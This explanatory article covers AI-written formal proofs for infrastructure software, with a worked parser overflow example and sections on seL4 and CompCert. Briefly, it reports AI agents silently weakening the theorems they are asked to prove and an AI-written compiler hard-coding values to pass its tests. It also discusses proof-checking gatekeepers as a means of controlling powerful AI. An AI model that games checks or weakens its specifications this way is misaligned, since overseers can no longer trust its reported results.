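# AI-generated formal proofs and the security of critical infrastructure software

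## The proposal and how a proof about software works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, a precise statement of a property the program should have. A specification might require that a program never write outside its own memory, or that a valve controller never open two particular valves at once. The proof is a text in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The tools for this go back to the 1960s, but for most of the time since, only specialists could use them, and they spent years on programs of a few thousand lines.

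Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write such proofs as well. Several researchers, a company and a government agency therefore want to apply formal verification to the software behind power grids, water supply, transport and telephone networks. Instead of patching faults one at a time, engineers would prove that whole classes of fault are absent. The proposal comes in several versions, but the argument underneath is roughly this:

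1. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought of trying.
2. So no attacker, however skilled, can find an input that makes the program break the proved property.
3. Until recently, proofs cost too much for almost all software.
4. Language models make proofs cheap.
5. The proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote them.
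6. Therefore engineers can prove the software that runs critical infrastructure secure.

The claims about inputs and attackers are mathematical. If a statement about all inputs is true, it holds however skilled the attacker is. The claims about cost are empirical, and they could easily hold for small programs and fail for large ones. The claim about the proof checker is partly mathematical, because it depends on whether the rules of a logic can lead from true statements to a false one, and partly empirical, because it depends on whether a particular checker implements those rules correctly.

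The conclusion also needs two empirical premises that the list leaves out. Someone has to be able to write down what "secure" means for a substation or a pumping station, and operators have to install the software once it exists. The post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* usefully distinguishes two ways security can fail. An attacker may get in because the program did not meet its specification, or because the program met it but the specification was wrong about the world. A proof rules out only the first kind of failure.

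### Who proposes it

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Their proposal rests on the observation that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. Powerful computers would run only software that carries a proof that it meets a specification. AI could discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof. Humans, with AI help, would keep charge of the specification, and AI would not write the proof checker. Securing critical infrastructure is one of the nearer-term uses they list, along with ordinary cybersecurity, privacy protocols and blockchains. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called the software half of the idea "vericoding", in which a person writes the formal specification and an AI system returns code together with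 a proof.

Their paper also argues that provable safety is the only reliable route. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement that holds under every interpretation of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find. This reasoning works for properties that have no proof, but it has little bearing on properties that nobody has proved yet. Nearly all software in use is in that second position, and any such program may still be perfectly safe. Tegmark and Omohundro also seem too quick to call it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, since an attacker who has stolen an engineer's password has valid credentials.

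In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) makes a narrower, economic case. He argues that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs has been lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would remove them, partly because users, not developers, pay for the bugs. Cheap proofs would reverse that. He adds that as AI writes more code, people will want a better way to check it than reading it all themselves. When he wrote in December 2025, a human specialist still had to guide the proof process, but he expected full automation within a few years. After that, he thinks culture will be more of a limit than technology.

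Leo de Moura created Lean, one of the main systems in which people and AI write proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he proposes rebuilding the foundations of modern software layer by layer, with proofs built in. The layers include cryptography, core libraries, databases, compilers, and the parsers and protocol code that every message passes through. He thinks general-purpose AI is already good enough and that the bottleneck is now the platform, meaning the feedback, automation and library of earlier results that a system like Lean offers. His view deserves some skepticism because he created such a platform, but the experiences described below fit it.

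Galois is an American company that does verification work for industry. Its *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* treats the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in one month, with AI help, as a warning, because an attacker with the same tools needs only one bug while the defender has to find them all. Galois proposes three steps. "Measure" means building benchmarks that show which verification tasks AI systems can do, and which of them will improve with larger models alone. "Hone" means using AI to improve the verification tools themselves and connect them, since they are now fragmented. "Protect" means applying the result to real critical systems, beginning where a guarantee would bring the most immediate benefit. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* introduces Metron and Praxis, two projects that begin the measurement work.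 Galois is developing Metron with the Kestrel Institute and Kry10, and one aim is to include the untidy parts of real software that existing benchmarks miss, such as concurrency and calls to the operating system.

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds Metron and also runs the largest programme of the group, Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as energy networks under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it changed course because general-purpose models were improving so fast that paying a team to develop specialised ones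 no longer seemed worthwhile. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the present version in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the £18 million meant for machine learning went to tools instead, and that the first applications are in cybersecurity. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for the cybersecurity work, with critical infrastructure as a priority. Funding applications are open on a rolling basis. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and an outside red team attacks what they build. The call's wording is much more modest than the argument's conclusion.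 On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for components whose "key security properties" have machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threat models and assumptions.

### What a proof connects, and what it takes for granted

The implementation is the code that runs. The specification is a separate and usually shorter statement of what that code must or must not do. For a single routine, it normally consists of a precondition, which lists what the routine may assume when it starts, and a postcondition, which lists what must be true when it finishes. A proof is a chain of reasoning showing that whenever the precondition holds, running the code makes the postcondition hold.

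People and AI systems write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A proof assistant contains a lot of code for finding proofs, but that code doesn't have to be correct, because a central proof checker verifies every step afterwards. The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, and de Moura speaks of a few thousand lines for Lean-like systems. He wants independent versions in different programming languages, so that a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement with the others.

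The trusted base is everything a proof assumes to be correct without proving it. It includes the proof checker and the formal model of the programming language, which is a mathematical description of what each instruction does. In many projects it also includes the compiler and the processor. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022), an article about proofs by the company Galois, notes that a proof may assume that the compiler is correct or that nobody attacks the hardware or the supply chain. It adds that some of Galois's proofs cover only fixed data sizes or a fixed number of loop iterations. The article concludes that verified systems may still contain bugs, which is a more careful claim than Galois's description of verification as the last patch a system needs.

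### A message parser with a fault

Suppose a controller in a substation receives commands over a network. Each message has one byte for the command, one byte giving the length of the data that follows, then the data, then two bytes of checksum. The whole message is therefore 4 bytes longer than its data. The controller has a 64-byte buffer for the data, so the longest message it should accept is 68 bytes. A programmer writes:

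```
total = length + 4
if total > 68: reject the message
otherwise: copy `length` bytes of data into the 64-byte buffer
```

The test suite tries lengths of 0, 1, 10, 64, 65, 100 and 200. The parser accepts the messages with up to 64 bytes of data, copies them correctly, and rejects the rest. Every test passes, and together they exercise every line.

The programmer, however, stored `total` in a single byte, which holds values from 0 to 255 and then wraps around to 0. If an attacker sends a length of 252, the sum is 256 and the stored value is 0. Because 0 is not greater than 68, the parser copies 252 bytes into a 64-byte buffer and overwrites the next 188 bytes of memory with data the attacker chose. Depending on what that memory held, this can be enough to take over the controller.

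Now the specification. The precondition is that the incoming message lies in a receive buffer of 259 bytes (the longest message the format allows) and that the data buffer has 64 bytes. It assumes nothing about the message's contents, because an attacker writes those. The postcondition is:

- the parser accepts the message exactly when `length` is at most 64;
- if it accepts, the data buffer begins with the `length` bytes of data from the message;
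- it changes no memory except the data buffer and its own variables.

The opening condition is important because, without it, a parser that rejected every message would satisfy the specification. Such a parser would protect the substation from attackers but would also block messages from its operators.

Most of the proof is routine. The interesting point is the copy instruction, where the proof has to establish that `length` is at most 64. Three facts are available there: `length` is between 0 and 255, `total` equals (length + 4) mod 256, and `total` is at most 68, since otherwise the parser would have rejected the message. So the statement to prove is

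for every length from 0 to 255: if (length + 4) mod 256 ≤ 68, then length ≤ 64.

A programmer would reason that `total` is length + 4, so length + 4 ≤ 68, so length ≤ 64. The proof checker rejects the first step. In the formal model of the language, one-byte addition wraps around, so `total` equals length + 4 only if length + 4 is less than 256. The programmer would therefore have to prove that `length` is at most 251, and the available facts don't establish that. For lengths up to 251, the programmer's reasoning is correct. For lengths from 252 to 255, `total` is between 0 and 3, so the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. No proof is possible, and the failed case identifies the four lengths an attacker could use.

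The repair is to compare `length` itself with 64. The program then tests the exact condition that must hold before the copy instruction runs. Adding "length is at most 251" to the precondition would be a bad repair. The proof checker would accept the resulting proof, but a precondition has to be met by whoever supplies the input, and here that is the attacker.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs, would find this fault almost at once, because four of the 256 possible lengths trigger it. If the message had a four-byte length field and the same mistake, the share would drop to about one in a billion. Good fuzzing tools might still catch it because they try extreme values on purpose, and de Moura treats testing and proof as complementary. A failed test proves that some input breaks the program, but passed tests cover only the inputs they tried. A proof establishes that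 no input breaks the stated property. This matters for security because attackers read the code and choose a length that triggers the fault, such as 252, instead of trying inputs at random. Heartbleed, a fault in the widely used OpenSSL library that also came from trusting a length supplied by the sender, survived two years of code review.

Ordinary tests hardly check some properties. De Moura gives the example of cryptographic code whose running time depends on the secret key. The code passes every functional test because its output is always correct, but an attacker can learn the key by measuring how long the code runs. A proof can rule out this leak, provided the specification covers timing and the formal model represents it.

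### How an agent writes a proof

An agent, in this setting, is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The loop is simple:

1. A person writes the specification, or at least reads and approves it, as a formal statement in the proof assistant.
2. The agent reads the code and the statement and drafts a proof, usually as an outline with smaller helper statements to fill in.
3. The agent runs the proof assistant, which either accepts the draft or returns the place where it failed, the facts available at that place and the statement still to prove.
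4. The agent works out what went wrong, changes the draft and runs it again.
5. The loop ends when no statement is left to prove.

For the parser, the output would show a `length` between 252 and 255 and the goal of proving that it is at most 64. A competent agent should then stop attempting the proof and report a bug.

The arrangement suits language models because their characteristic failure, confident nonsense, wastes only computing time here. As Kleppmann points out, the proof checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Tegmark and Omohundro explain that finding a valid proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. De Moura adds that detailed feedback after each step helps an agent far more than a simple pass or fail. Tests are a weaker check on AI-written code. De Moura cites a C compiler, written by AI agents, that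 contained hard-coded values whose only purpose was to satisfy its test suite. Dalrymple likewise expects a proof checker to be much harder to game than tests, since a proof has to cover all cases.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by one of the developers of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, gives a first-hand account of the loop in use. The developer had once tried to prove a particular compiler step correct, but found it too laborious and put it aside. In February 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced the proof, which was about 7,800 lines long, in about four days. The developer's short opening instruction was to study the existing proof for a related compiler step and use the same technique. The developer wrote no proof code, but chose which part to attack next and explained the reasoning in plain language when the agent got stuck. At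 times the agent ran unattended for many hours and finished whole lemmas. The existing proof, which was comparable, had taken the developer several months by hand. Because the agent used it as a template, its work was more adaptation than invention, as is a lot of verification work.

The same account reports that agents sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, which makes the proof easier but less useful. The bad repair to the parser would be an example. Proof assistants also have placeholders (Lean's is the word "sorry") that let a writer skip a step for now, and a proof that still contains one has not established that step. Software can find the placeholders. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presents a toolkit that lists every placeholder and added axiom in a project, with a reason for each. A weakened statement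 is harder to catch because it is still a valid theorem, though not the intended one. Once the statement is fixed, nobody needs to trust the language model for the proof, but people still have to make sure the model does not weaken the statement. Ammann writes of ARIA's programme that as agents take over the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and that how much the agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

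### How far cheaper proofs reach

The usual benchmark for cost is seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines whose proof took about 20 person-years. What that implies for larger programs is the weakest part of the argument. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts together the few measurements there are. Effort seems to grow in proportion to the length of the proof, the length of the proof with the square of the length of the specification, and the length of the specification in proportion to that of the code. If so, effort grows with the square of the code. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of *n* lines would need

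effort = 20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years,

divided by whatever speed-up AI provides. The analysis then supposes a huge project of 7,500 person-years, an old estimate of what it took to write the Linux kernel. By the formula, that would pay for the verification of about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one (the analysis itself rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and a million). Linux today has around 40 million lines. Because of the square, making proofs a hundred times cheaper makes the largest affordable program only ten times bigger.

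The analysis estimated that a speed-up of three to ten times was most plausible over the next few years. That already looks too low for some work, since the CertiRocq proof took four days compared with several months, a speed-up of twenty times or more. The quadratic growth in effort is also open to doubt. If a large program divides into parts with clean boundaries, engineers can prove each part separately, and the total effort is the sum of the effort for each part. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to work for most software because good programmers already build and reason about programs in pieces. De Moura also expects it to work for components that share precise specifications. Old code that grew without such boundaries, which is common in infrastructure, is a harder case.

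For now, the analysis recommends small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as the SQLite database or the zlib compression library, and only with a plan for getting people to adopt the result. It acknowledges that its cost estimates rest on a single data point, the seL4 proof.

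## seL4: an operating system kernel proved by hand

Those cost estimates start from the seL4 kernel, which a team at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales wrote in C and proved correct in Isabelle. The team finished the main proof on 29 July 2009, long before language models could help, and the project has extended it since. The project's records show what the proof covers, where the effort went and where faults still turn up.

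### Why a small kernel limits an intruder

The kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where software can read and write any memory and control any device. An attacker who exploits a fault there controls the whole computer. Linux and other mainstream systems also run drivers, file systems and network code in that mode, for a total of tens of millions of lines. A microkernel keeps only the functions that cannot work anywhere else, such as switching between programs, controlling access to memory and passing messages. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel isolates from one another. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, according to an overview by one of its creators (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

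Suppose the faulty message parser from the substation example ran on seL4, in a separate component from the code that opens and closes circuit breakers. An attacker who sends the length 252 may still take over the parser, but can then use only the parser's capabilities. A capability is a token that programs cannot forge and that gives its holder stated rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. If the parser holds only a capability for a channel to the breaker component, the attacker can send messages over that channel but cannot read the breaker component's memory or change its code. Those messages could still be enough to open a breaker if the breaker component executes every command it receives. Someone still has to write code that checks commands at the boundary isolation creates between the components.

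A small kernel can still have serious bugs. Heiser notes that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, all commercial systems built on microkernels, have had critical vulnerabilities. The separation between components on a microkernel depends on its few thousand lines of code, so the team wanted to prove that code correct.

### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the same kernel at three levels of detail, all of them expressed in Isabelle:

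- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, states what each request to the kernel does but leaves open how.
- The executable specification, 13,000 lines, fixes the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which the kernel's designers could run and test.
- The C code, 8,700 lines, is the version that runs. The programmers wrote it by hand for speed, and another tool translated it into Isabelle using a formal model of C.

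The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows the difference. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) that is ready, or else the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

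Refinement connects the levels. The team treated each level as a machine that moves from state to state, and defined a relation R that holds when a detailed state *s* represents an abstract state *a*. They then proved, for every possible step:

if R(*s*, *a*) holds and the detailed machine can move from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract machine can move from *a* to some *a′* for which R(*s′*, *a′*) holds.

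Every run of the detailed machine therefore matches a run that the abstract one allows. The team proved this once between the executable and abstract specifications and once between the C code and the executable specification. Together the proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification, a property called functional correctness. In the proof, user programs may change their own memory and registers in any way between requests, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Under the assumptions described below, the kernel never crashes, never loops forever, and never overruns a buffer because of a malformed request.

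Refinement only limits behaviour to what the specification allows. Since the abstract scheduler may always choose the idle thread, a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy that part of the abstract specification. The real kernel is more constrained because its C code must also follow the priority rule in the executable specification. But an engineer cannot conclude from the abstract specification alone that a critical task will ever run.

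Most of the work went into proving invariants, statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof between the two specifications. One of the simpler ones is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and for each one they had to show that every kernel operation preserved it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

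Verification also found 144 bugs in the C code. Student projects and a port to another processor had already found 16 before verification began in earnest. In one of the 144, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code compared the result with zero. Many of the bugs were simple typing mistakes, but a good number could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

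### From the C code to the machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that the GCC compiler translated the C code correctly. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed that assumption for the verified functions without proving anything about GCC in general. They checked a single compilation of the C code, by then 9,500 lines, into 11,736 machine instructions. Their tools converted the C code and the machine code into a common, simpler language. Automatic solvers then proved, function by function, that the machine code refined the C.

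As an alternative, Sewell and colleagues tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. They found the result unsatisfactory because CompCert's formal model of C might differ from the one in the seL4 proof, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard. Their own method requires only that GCC's output agree with the meaning that the seL4 proof gives to the C code, even if GCC doesn't follow the standard.

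The complete result held at GCC's optimisation level 1, where the kernel ran 15–20% slower than at its usual level 2. It also added two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, to the trusted base. In *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the project, concedes that the solvers offer less assurance than Isabelle.

### The security theorems

A kernel could match its specification and still leak information from one component to another, if the specification allowed it. The team therefore proved security properties of the abstract specification, and refinement ensures that the code has them too. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that these proofs took much less effort than the first one because the abstract specification is much simpler than the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the conditions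 under which the proofs hold.

- **Integrity.** A program cannot change data without authority to write to it. The system's builder must not give components that should be separate write access to each other.
- **Availability.** A program cannot take away another's resources without authority. For memory, this follows from integrity together with a proof that programs cannot gain authority beyond the access policy. For processor time, it also needs an analysis of how long kernel operations take and a schedule that the kernel enforces.
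- **Confidentiality.** A program cannot learn another's data without authority, even by inference, because whatever the other program does, the first one observes the same thing. This holds only between the separate domains that the kernel's domain scheduler runs in turn, and it does not cover leaks through timing.
- **Verified start-up.** The builder writes down which component gets which capabilities, and a verified program sets the system up accordingly. This spares the builder from checking the running system by hand, but the written description can still be a bad one.

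None of these theorems is about what the components do with the messages they are allowed to exchange.

### What the proofs take for granted

The Foundation's list of assumptions is unusually complete. The proofs take the following to be correct:

- the hardware, which must behave as its formal model predicts;
- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel;
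- the management of caches and of the processor's store of address translations;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which put the kernel into its first valid state;
- part of the argument about how the kernel sees its own memory, where a person could have overlooked a condition;
- the logic and the proof checker, which the Foundation considers much the least likely to fail.

The proofs also assume that no device misuses direct memory access. Many devices, including network controllers, can read and write memory without going through the processor, which bypasses the protection that keeps programs apart. A compromised driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel. The kernel cannot prevent this by itself, as a contributor to the seL4 mailing list explained, so whoever builds a system has to deal with it. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict what a device reaches, but according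 to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the current proofs covers it. The Foundation says that drivers for devices that use direct memory access need to be verified separately. This matters for infrastructure because the network driver is often the first code an outside attacker reaches.

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found defects in every class of unverified code. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one on 32-bit Arm, where a program with enough capabilities could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The defect was in every earlier version, including the configuration with the most complete set of proofs. The proofs did not rule it out because they assume that cache maintenance works correctly,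 and the theorem that the kernel never crashes is valid only under that assumption. The developers rated the defect critical, although the usual frameworks for building seL4 systems do not grant the necessary capabilities.

Version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, came with an audit of code that is included in verified configurations but not covered by the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed in that version.

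### Which processor, which proof

"seL4 is verified" can mean quite different things depending on the processor and settings. The table combines the Foundation's list with its 2026 announcements. A dash means the Foundation lists no completed proof. The fast path is hand-optimised code for the most common messages.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code | Verified start-up |
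|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting guest operating systems | yes | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | yes | yes | yes (2026) | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, without fast path | yes | yes | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | yes (2026) | – | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, without fast path | – | – | – | – |

Only one 32-bit configuration has the full set of proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* mentions that researchers have built machine-code verification tools for 64-bit RISC-V, but the Foundation's list does not yet include a result. The proofs all cover a single processor core, so an operator who wants seL4 to run on several cores currently has to use an unverified version.

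The confidentiality proof for AArch64 is the newest of the security results. Proofcraft, a company that the leaders of the seL4 verification founded, completed it in the second half of 2026. Functional correctness and integrity had already been proved, so the C code on 64-bit Arm now has a full proof of isolation, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft (2026) writes in the abstract of a conference talk that the AArch64 security proofs were the first to cover virtual processors for guest operating systems and floating-point state. Their contents can stay in the physical registers after the kernel switches to another program, so the proof has to show that no information from them reaches that program, which Barry says required new proof techniques. Neither his abstract nor the announcement mentions any use of AI.

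### What it cost

Published figures for the effort behind the seL4 proof differ by a factor of two, mostly because they cover different work. The 20 person-years include 11 for the proof specific to seL4 and about 9 for proof tools, libraries and research that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2009 that proving another kernel of this kind by the same method would take 6 person-years.

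The length of the proof also depends on the date. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) reported 100,000 lines for a proof about the executable specification, before the C code was included. By 2009 the proof relating the two specifications had 110,000 lines and the proof about the C code had 55,000, or 165,000 in total. Libraries, the general framework and automatically generated proofs bring this to the often quoted 200,000. With the security theorems and support for more processors, the total reached 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications in 2014 and more than a million by 2026.

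In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser objects to authors who say that 200,000 lines of proof took 20 person-years. He gives 165,000 lines and 11 person-years instead, though his own 2026 overview pairs 11 person-years with 200,000 lines. Replacing 20 with 11 in the formula for how much code can be verified raises the estimate for 7,500 person-years without AI from 190,000 lines to about 260,000.

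Designing, coding and proving seL4 cost less than $400 per line, again excluding the reusable tools, according to Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). That is roughly $3.5 million for 8,700 lines. The 2009 paper cites an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certification at a high security level, which would come to $87 million without proving the code correct. However, the verified kernel cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, according to *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017).

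### Why larger programs may cost disproportionately more

The quadratic growth in the earlier cost formula comes largely from a 2015 paper by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large software verifications. For each lemma, they compared the length of the proof with the size of the statement, measured as the number of distinct definitions it depends on. In every project, proof length grew with the square of statement size.

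The finding fits the team's experience with invariants. Doubling both the operations and the invariants in a program quadruples the number of operation-invariant pairs to check.

The relation is a weaker basis for forecasts. In the 2017 paper, it was usually much weaker until the researchers discounted definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. An experienced engineer might guess which definitions those are, but nobody knows for certain until the proof exists. The multiplier also varied widely between projects. Matichuk and colleagues measured single lemmas, while the cost formula applies to whole specifications, and Klein and colleagues say that the two sizes have yet to be shown to correlate. A later study of a large public archive of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software verification was well represented among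 them.

If the relation holds for whole programs, dividing a program into parts greatly reduces the work of verifying it. By extrapolation from seL4, a tightly connected program of 100,000 lines would take 1,100 person-years to verify. Ten independent parts of 10,000 lines each would take 110 in total, plus the work of proving that they fit together. Heiser doubts that anyone could split seL4 this way, because nearly everything in it depends on everything else. The designers had already moved whatever they could separate out of the kernel.

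The programs that run on top of the kernel are better candidates for automatic verification. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's university builds on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each. Because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them, engineers can verify each one separately, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can do this. For infrastructure software, this approach seems more promising than verifying large existing programs as a whole, though it requires rewriting a lot of code.

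Heiser also warns against comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code. A low ratio may only mean that the developers proved less about their code. For example, proving that a sorting routine returns a list in ascending order takes fewer lines than proving that the same routine's list also contains exactly the original numbers.

### The cost of changing verified code

Software in use keeps changing, and each change may invalidate the old proof. The seL4 team made several kinds of change during the first proof, and the 2009 paper records how much effort they took.

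Local optimisations took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, address spaces and Arm page tables took several months to design and implement and another one and a half to two person-years to verify, about a third of all the proof effort up to then.

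The change that took the most work to verify added a new kind of capability, which the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes after one reply. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, 17% of the original effort, because it broke invariants that other proofs relied on. An operator therefore cannot judge how much work a change will require from the number of lines it touches.

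The real-time version of seL4 shows the same problem on a larger scale. It changes much of the kernel's code and interface so that critical and less critical tasks can share a processor. Verifying this version had long been a priority for the project, but Proofcraft only completed the proof of functional correctness on RISC-V in 2026, and the port of that proof to 64-bit Arm is still in progress. Users who needed the real-time features had to run an unverified kernel in the meantime. Even before they were finished, the proofs uncovered a number of the faults that version 16.0.0 fixed.

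Other projects have the same difficulty. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of practitioners in industry and universities, found that keeping proofs up to date as software evolves is a major barrier with no mature solution. Verified code needs fewer changes, because nobody has to fix implementation bugs in the parts that the proof covers. But a power company with a verified controller would still need people or tools able to repair the proof after other changes, for as long as the controller stayed in service.

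## Verified compilers: CompCert and the nftables firewall compiler

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a compiler bug can produce instructions that lack a property the source code has. The first seL4 proof was about C code, so the team needed a separate project to show that GCC had translated that code faithfully. Many projects verify source code but not its translation.

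*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a C function that stores 1 in one variable and 255 in another, then returns whether the first is greater. The function should return 0, meaning no, but the version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return 1. The length check in the substation parser also compares two small numbers. Even if an engineer proved that the repaired source code rejects every length above 64, a compiler with a similar fault could still produce a parser that accepts 252.

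Testing suffers less from this problem because testers run the compiled program. Leroy, CompCert's main developer, points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that compiler faults matter most for the most carefully verified software, since nearly all verification tools work on source code. Makers of safety-critical software often respond by turning off the compiler's optimisations and reviewing the generated assembly by hand. This is slow, and turning off optimisations doesn't remove all the faults. With optimisations off, Yang and colleagues found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler, and 11 of these 23 made the compiler produce wrong code rather than crash.

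Programmers who use a memory-safe language also depend on the compiler to enforce memory safety. The Rust compiler is supposed to reject any program that could access invalid memory, unless the programmer has marked the code as unsafe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked its model Claude to prove that this guarantee holds, and Claude returned dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory it has already released. The bug had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

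### What CompCert's theorem states

CompCert is a C compiler that Leroy and his colleagues wrote in Rocq together with a proof of its correctness. The theorem is about a program's observable behaviour, which consists of its inputs and outputs in order and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". Going wrong means doing something the C standard leaves undefined, such as writing outside an array. For a source program *S* and compiled code *C*, the theorem is:

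if the compiler turns *S* into *C* without reporting an error, and *S* cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of *C* is a behaviour of *S*.

This property is called semantic preservation. If someone has also proved that every behaviour of the source satisfies a specification about observable behaviour, the compiled code satisfies it too.

The theorem allows some differences between the behaviours of *S* and *C*, because requiring an exact match would forbid ordinary compilation. The C language often leaves open which part of an expression the program evaluates first, and the compiler has to choose. The compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses, so a program that would have divided by zero no longer does.

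A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't protect a program that goes wrong. If a programmer compiled the faulty substation parser with CompCert, a message with length 252 could still overwrite memory. Yang and colleagues mention a related case in Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted code. After a routine change to the source, the code shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. C allows a compiler to do this, so a verified compiler could have done the same.

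This definition of behaviour also omits details that matter for security, such as how long a computation takes and what remains in memory afterwards. A compiler could satisfy the theorem and still delete the instructions that erase a secret key after use, since no output depends on them.

### One compiler pass, step by step

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. If one pass preserves behaviour from language A to language B, and the next from B to C, the two together preserve it from A to C, so the proofs can be combined to cover the whole translation.

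For each pass, the developers proved a simulation, meaning that whenever the original program takes a step, the translated one can take one or more steps with the same inputs and outputs and reach a matching state. The refinement proofs for seL4 also relate matching states of two programs, but in the opposite direction.

Leroy's main example is register allocation. Programs use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage places inside it. Here is a four-line program before and after allocation to two registers, R1 and R2:

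```
1:  a = input()        R1 = input()
2:  b = a + 4          R2 = R1 + 4
3:  c = a + b          R1 = R1 + R2
4:  output(c)          output(R1)
```

The definition of "match" can't require every variable to always equal its register. If the input is 10, then after line 3 the variable `a` is still 10, while R1, which held `a`, now holds 24. The translation is still correct because no later line reads `a`.

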